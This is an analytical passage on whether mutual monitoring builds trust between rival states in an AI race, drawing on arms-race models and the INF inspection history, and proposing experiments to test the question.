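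The damage could come from what each state knows about the other's monitoring. If the weaker monitor realises that its rival could probably get away with cheating, it may start out thinking the rival is only 45% likely to comply. A clean report then raises its confidence to 62%, barely above where it started in the original example. The better monitor may start at 75%, since cheating would be so risky for its rival, and a clean report raises that to 97%. The gap between the two states' confidence after clean reports grows from 19 points to 35.

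A state may also see its rival's actions accurately but misunderstand them. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, who argued that each side interpreted the other's arms purchases as hostile, which intensified the arms race. Satellites would have given each side a more accurate count of the other's weapons, but not shown why it was buying them. Similarly, a government could see hostile intent in data centres that a rival is building for hospitals and banks.

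Someone already certain of a rival's bad faith may learn nothing from even a perfect record of compliance. Allan Krass, whom Wheeler and colleagues quote, wrote in 1985 that some American officials treated Soviet compliance as a disguise for hidden cheating. Krass thought that under such assumptions, verification would lead only to demands for more verification and to greater distrust. When the INF Treaty was new, the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that if inspectors found nothing at a suspicious site, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. Inspections would be most reassuring when Americans already believed that the Soviets were complying.

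### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Monitoring can also show rivals how far ahead or behind they are, which may affect how carefully they develop AI even if it doesn't make them trust each other more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI system.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

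With two teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, *s* = μ/(2*e*).
- If each knows only its own capability *x*, *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If both know both capabilities, *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's advantage.

Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. Applying the formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | *e* = 1, μ = 2 |
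|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 67% | 23% | 42% |

In every case, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Each team then has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether it needs to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When both capabilities are public, a leader with a small advantage has to neglect safety to stay ahead.

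Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the first column, where enmity is moderate and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. It becomes more dangerous when capability matters more. Public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge at the highest level of enmity.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. A state with the higher score usually wins, but not always. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

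exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5, and a 99% chance if *m* is 50.

The earlier result often reverses when luck affects the race. When *m* is low, public information is safer than private information, because cutting corners gains a state little and states that know they are far apart in capability compete less. When *m* is high and enmity is strong, the danger that two closely matched states will cut corners outweighs this benefit. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the change comes at *m* = 6. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information in their model either, though they admit that real states usually know something about their own capabilities.

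Their historical examples are mixed. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented much of this. But Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly demonstrated Soviet ability in the same month and led Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme.

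Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race and the space race as separate, the first with private information and the second with public information. That is hard to accept, because the same two governments were competing in both, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified missile. Americans probably reacted to the missile claims partly because they had seen the satellite.

Neither model includes an agreement to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information could play a different role if states could base their behaviour on what they saw the other do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows why, using a model of competing AI firms. When the danger is great enough, each firm would like to stop if the others stopped too. But if they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes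 a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping a rival will give up first.

States may be safer if they know whether a rival has stopped but not exactly how close its models are to their own. A pass-or-fail report on compliance could show only whether the rival has stopped, while a full inspection of a laboratory's unreleased models would reveal both. This may matter for the United States and China, whose best models are only months apart. If both governments believed that a small lead would be decisive, learning how close they were could encourage each to take more risks.

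Uncertainty about who will win may also restrain the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. A leader certain of its position might race, but uncertainty can leave both countries unable to count on winning. An inspection that confirmed a large lead could therefore make a moratorium less attractive to the leader.

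Sharing knowledge can have the opposite effect if it is part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker state gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The weaker state's reason to stay in the pact would then not depend only on its ability to catch cheating.

### What missile inspections did for US-Soviet relations

The American and Soviet INF inspectors seem to have got on well. In the first six weeks, American teams made 108 inspections in the Soviet Union, and Soviet teams checked 26 of the 31 sites in Western Europe and the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Colonel Shabalin, a Soviet official, told the news agency TASS that the inspections had produced good working relations. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* described Soviet inspectors wearing baseball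 hats they had bought at an air base museum, with the insignia of American bombers and fighters.

The Americans preferred advanced instruments and the Soviets simpler ones, but the two sides still cooperated, perhaps because they had similar rights of access. They could take disagreements to a joint commission in Geneva, which spent much of its first 18 months on the permanent monitoring of missile factories.

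Inspectors have an interest in saying that inspections worked, and friendship between inspectors does not by itself make their governments friendly. The treaty provided for 13 years of on-site inspections, which a Carnegie Endowment (2007) article called unparalleled in their intrusiveness. The same article described worsening relations between Russia and the West. Whatever trust the inspectors had built did not prevent this.

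The timing also makes it hard to credit inspections with the growth in US-Soviet trust in the late 1980s. Wheeler and colleagues trace Gorbachev's trust in Reagan to their meetings in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, well before the first INF inspections. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before Reykjavik. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles had to include limits on American missile defence, and in June he agreed to on-site inspections.

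According to Wheeler and colleagues, Gorbachev was much less sure that Reagan could deliver than that he meant well, because Reagan's party had lost control of the Senate and a scandal over arms sales to Iran had weakened him. Reagan offered few concessions in return, but his administration agreed not to undermine the Soviet system or boast about Soviet concessions. Wheeler and colleagues think this restraint was enough to convince Gorbachev that he could safely go further.

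Much of the evidence for this account comes from memoirs, which can make trust look stronger than it was. In 1996 Gorbachev described an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz as a milestone, but at the time he told the Politburo that he was disappointed and that Shultz was too close to the military-industrial complex. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic pressure also mattered, but argue that Gorbachev's main rivals for the leadership would have responded to it with more confrontation.

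The INF case therefore supports the claim that some trust can help a government accept inspections. It is weaker evidence that the inspections then created more trust, because so much else was changing between the two countries.

### Officials, domestic opponents and the public

Even leaders who trust each other may need inspections to persuade their own governments. Wheeler and colleagues think that Reagan and Gorbachev could not have won over the doubters in their governments without strict verification. Not all Soviet leaders shared Gorbachev's trust in Reagan. The General Staff opposed inspections of conventional forces and lost the argument in the Politburo in 1986. Before that, its chief, Marshal Akhromeyev, had repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, of treason for supporting inspections.

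Monitoring can also give opponents of an agreement something to attack. CargoScan, the X-ray sensor for the Soviet missile factory, was the only part of INF verification to fall behind schedule. The Moscow Times (2015) describes how Senator Jesse Helms and other American opponents used the delay to argue that peace was not verifiable, even though the rest of the inspections were going well. An AI agreement that relied on new equipment could easily give its opponents the same argument.

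Surveys show broad public support for negotiation but provide little evidence about verification. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84% to 88% of Americans, across both parties, supported arms control talks with Russia and China, although they knew little about particular agreements. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) covers 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who also reported limited knowledge. Its experiment tested attitudes to the use of nuclear and chemical weapons. Neither study compared support for the same agreement with and without inspections, so neither shows how much verification adds to public support.

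Officials may respond differently from voters. In a separate experiment, Smetana and colleagues tested whether the level of public support for a nuclear strike changed the views of British members of parliament and American and British government employees, using scenarios in which that support varied. This experiment was also about the use of weapons, but the same approach could test how officials react to monitoring.

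Experiments on AI have so far focused more on racing than on agreements. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to less safe development. If real developers behave similarly, monitoring that revealed a large gap could make the trailing developer more reckless, contrary to Emery-Xu and colleagues' expectation that rivals compete less when they are far apart.

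### Evidence that would decide between the claims

Researchers could begin by asking officials, before and after a period of inspections, how likely the rival is to have complied and how likely it would be to comply if nobody were watching. If only the first estimate rose, monitoring would be replacing trust. If both rose, and rose more than in a similar relationship without inspections, monitoring would probably be building trust as well.

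An experiment could test whether unequal monitoring damages trust. Officials in both countries would read about the same AI agreement, but one group would read that each side could catch 50% of violations, and the other that their own side could catch 50% and the rival 90%. If inequality damages trust, the second group should think worse of the rival and be less willing to stay in the agreement, even though its own monitoring is no weaker. To detect a fall in support from 60% to 50% reliably, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group. It would be difficult to recruit that many officials who work on AI or arms control, though easy to recruit that many voters.

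Interruptions in monitoring are a harder test of trust, because governments then have to act on what they believe. When inspections stop, a government that has come to trust its rival should be slower to prepare for cheating than one that relied entirely on inspections. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, it said it would still observe the limits on warheads and launchers. This isn't clear evidence that trust outlasted inspections, because both countries still had satellites and exceeding the limits would have been expensive.

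For AI, the new US-China incident channel could provide some early evidence with little effort. If one government reported a serious incident that the other could not have discovered, and the report embarrassed the government making it, this would be the kind of costly signal that Kydd describes, unlike a report of something already in the newspapers.
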